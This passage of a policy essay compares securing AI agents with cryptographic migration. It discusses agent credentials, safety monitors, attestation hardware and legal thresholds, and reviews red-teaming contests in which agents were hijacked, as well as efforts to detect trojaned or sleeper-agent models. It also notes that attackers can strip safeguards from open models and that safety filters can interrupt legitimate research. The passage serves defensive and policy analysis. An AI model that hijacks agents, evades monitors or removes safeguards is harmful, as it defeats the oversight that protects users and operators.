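Two of the differences have shrunk as a result. Cryptographers now also face attacks they cannot specify in advance, and the threat comes from repeated advances rather than the arrival of one machine. The merger also creates a new problem, because a single advance in AI could weaken both a monitor and the signatures on its logs, so that safeguards that looked independent fail together. The manufacturer's telephone call to confirm a large order, or a mechanical lock on its loading gate, becomes more valuable because it depends on neither the monitor nor the signatures.

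The purchasing agent is unlikely to break its own credentials. The discoveries came from unreleased models with large computing budgets, and the manufacturer would notice an agent that spent 60 hours working on lattices. But once someone has found a fast attack, any agent that obtains the program can run it.

*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) asks who should own the AI that judges whether cryptography is secure. It cites Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that trust in a cipher must never depend on secrecy, and calls for open models that anyone can inspect. It also criticizes commercial models' safety filters for often interrupting legitimate research. Open models would also help people who want to find a way to break a cipher and keep it secret. On balance, they still seem worth having for testing candidate standards, because without them outsiders have to trust a few companies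 about which candidates resisted attack.

### Where each lesson applies

A single verdict on the comparison would be misleading because credentials and monitors differ so much. The table applies the three main lessons to four safeguards, including attestation hardware, which signs statements about what software a machine is running.

| Safeguard | Agility: make it replaceable | Migration time: start before the warning runs out | Retroactive exposure: protect early what can't be recalled |
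|---|---|---|---|
| Agent credentials | Holds: software can renew them every month | Holds: the slowest supplier sets the date | In part: a recorded API key may still work, but nobody can go back and redo an old log-in |
| Attestation hardware | Fails for most chips: the maker fixes the key at the factory | Holds: hardware takes longest to replace | In part: a forger can invent old statements, but timestamps protect the real ones |
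| Monitoring models | In part: swapping is easy, but nobody can reliably rank the candidates | Fails: agents keep improving, so there is no finished state to reach | In part: a thief can practise on a stolen copy, but only until the owner changes the monitor |
| Legal thresholds | In part: officials can change a number quickly if the law lets them | Holds: legislation takes years | Holds: a new threshold can't recall published weights |

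The migration lesson fails for monitors because Mosca's inequality assumes there is a final, secure system to migrate to, which monitors don't have. A company should still measure how long it takes to change monitors, but it can use the result only to work out how often it will fall behind, not when it will be safe.

Law has a similar problem to cryptography. *Regulating at the Speed of Autonomy* (2026) argues that legislative cycles can't keep up with AI that changes after deployment, and engineers make the same complaint about keys built into chips. Bullock (2026) wants governments to build the powers and expertise now that they may need later, which is a legal form of crypto-agility. Neither approach helps with models that are already public. Lawfare warns that attackers can remove the safeguards from an open model after its release, so a government may have to set a much stricter threshold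 for publishing one.

### An AI version of the NIST competition

NIST's contests built trust in the remaining designs by eliminating others. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) collected the losing entries and counted how many dropped out in each round. In the post-quantum contest, where attackers could read every design in full, 37 entries dropped out in the first round, 15 in the second, 8 in the third and 3 in the fourth.

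A counterpart for AI would need people to submit defences as well as attacks, but most contests so far have invited only attacks. The contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) offered $171,800 for breaking agents built on 22 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes another, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. Such contests show buyers which models are weak, but they don't produce a defence that everyone can adopt.

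The contest also needs to test usefulness, or a defence could win by refusing everything. Security Arena, which Jain and colleagues ran in March and April 2026, included such a test. Participants submitted 20 defences and 21 attackers. All used the same small open-weight model, so only the surrounding software differed. Attackers won about 20 per cent of the 17,584 scored battles, and the best and worst defences were 26.5 percentage points apart. In separate checks, the defences gave a helpful answer to 93 per cent of ordinary requests at the first attempt. Security Arena is the closest anyone has come to NIST's format, but it lasted two months, used one model and didn't lead to a standard.

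ARIA plans to open a larger contest in early 2027 through *Scaling Trust*, a British government research programme with nearly £50 million. AI agents will run small businesses that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products, while other teams earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA wants to score the agents on both their work and their security, and to track progress over time. The manufacturer's purchasing agent would be a good candidate to enter. ARIA also funds theoretical research that could eventually replace some of this testing with guarantees.

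The United States has most of what it needs for such a contest but does not run one. NIST has already evaluated entries in an open competition to detect hidden malicious behaviour in AI models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, IARPA Host Challenge to Detect Trojan Attacks Against AI Systems* (2023). In January 2026 CAISI asked the public, through the Federal Register (2026), how to measure the security of agents. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that NIST define three levels of security for AI developers, each matched to a stronger kind of attacker, which would give entrants targets. IFP's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a $250 million pilot that would pair attacks on AI systems with work on defences.

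The likely obstacles are money and access to models. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts CAISI's budget at about a tenth of its British counterpart's. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the sponsor of a prize typically pays only for success, so prizes would help a little. But a referee also needs the strongest models as attackers, including unreleased ones that only their developers can provide.

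A competition for agent defences would need to differ from NIST's in two ways. NIST could publish every break immediately because nobody depended on the candidates. A new jailbreak may work on products that millions of people use, so the organisers would have to give developers time to respond before publishing it. NIST's winners also remain standards until someone retires them, whereas a winning defence for agents should lose its status after a year unless it survives another round against that year's attackers.
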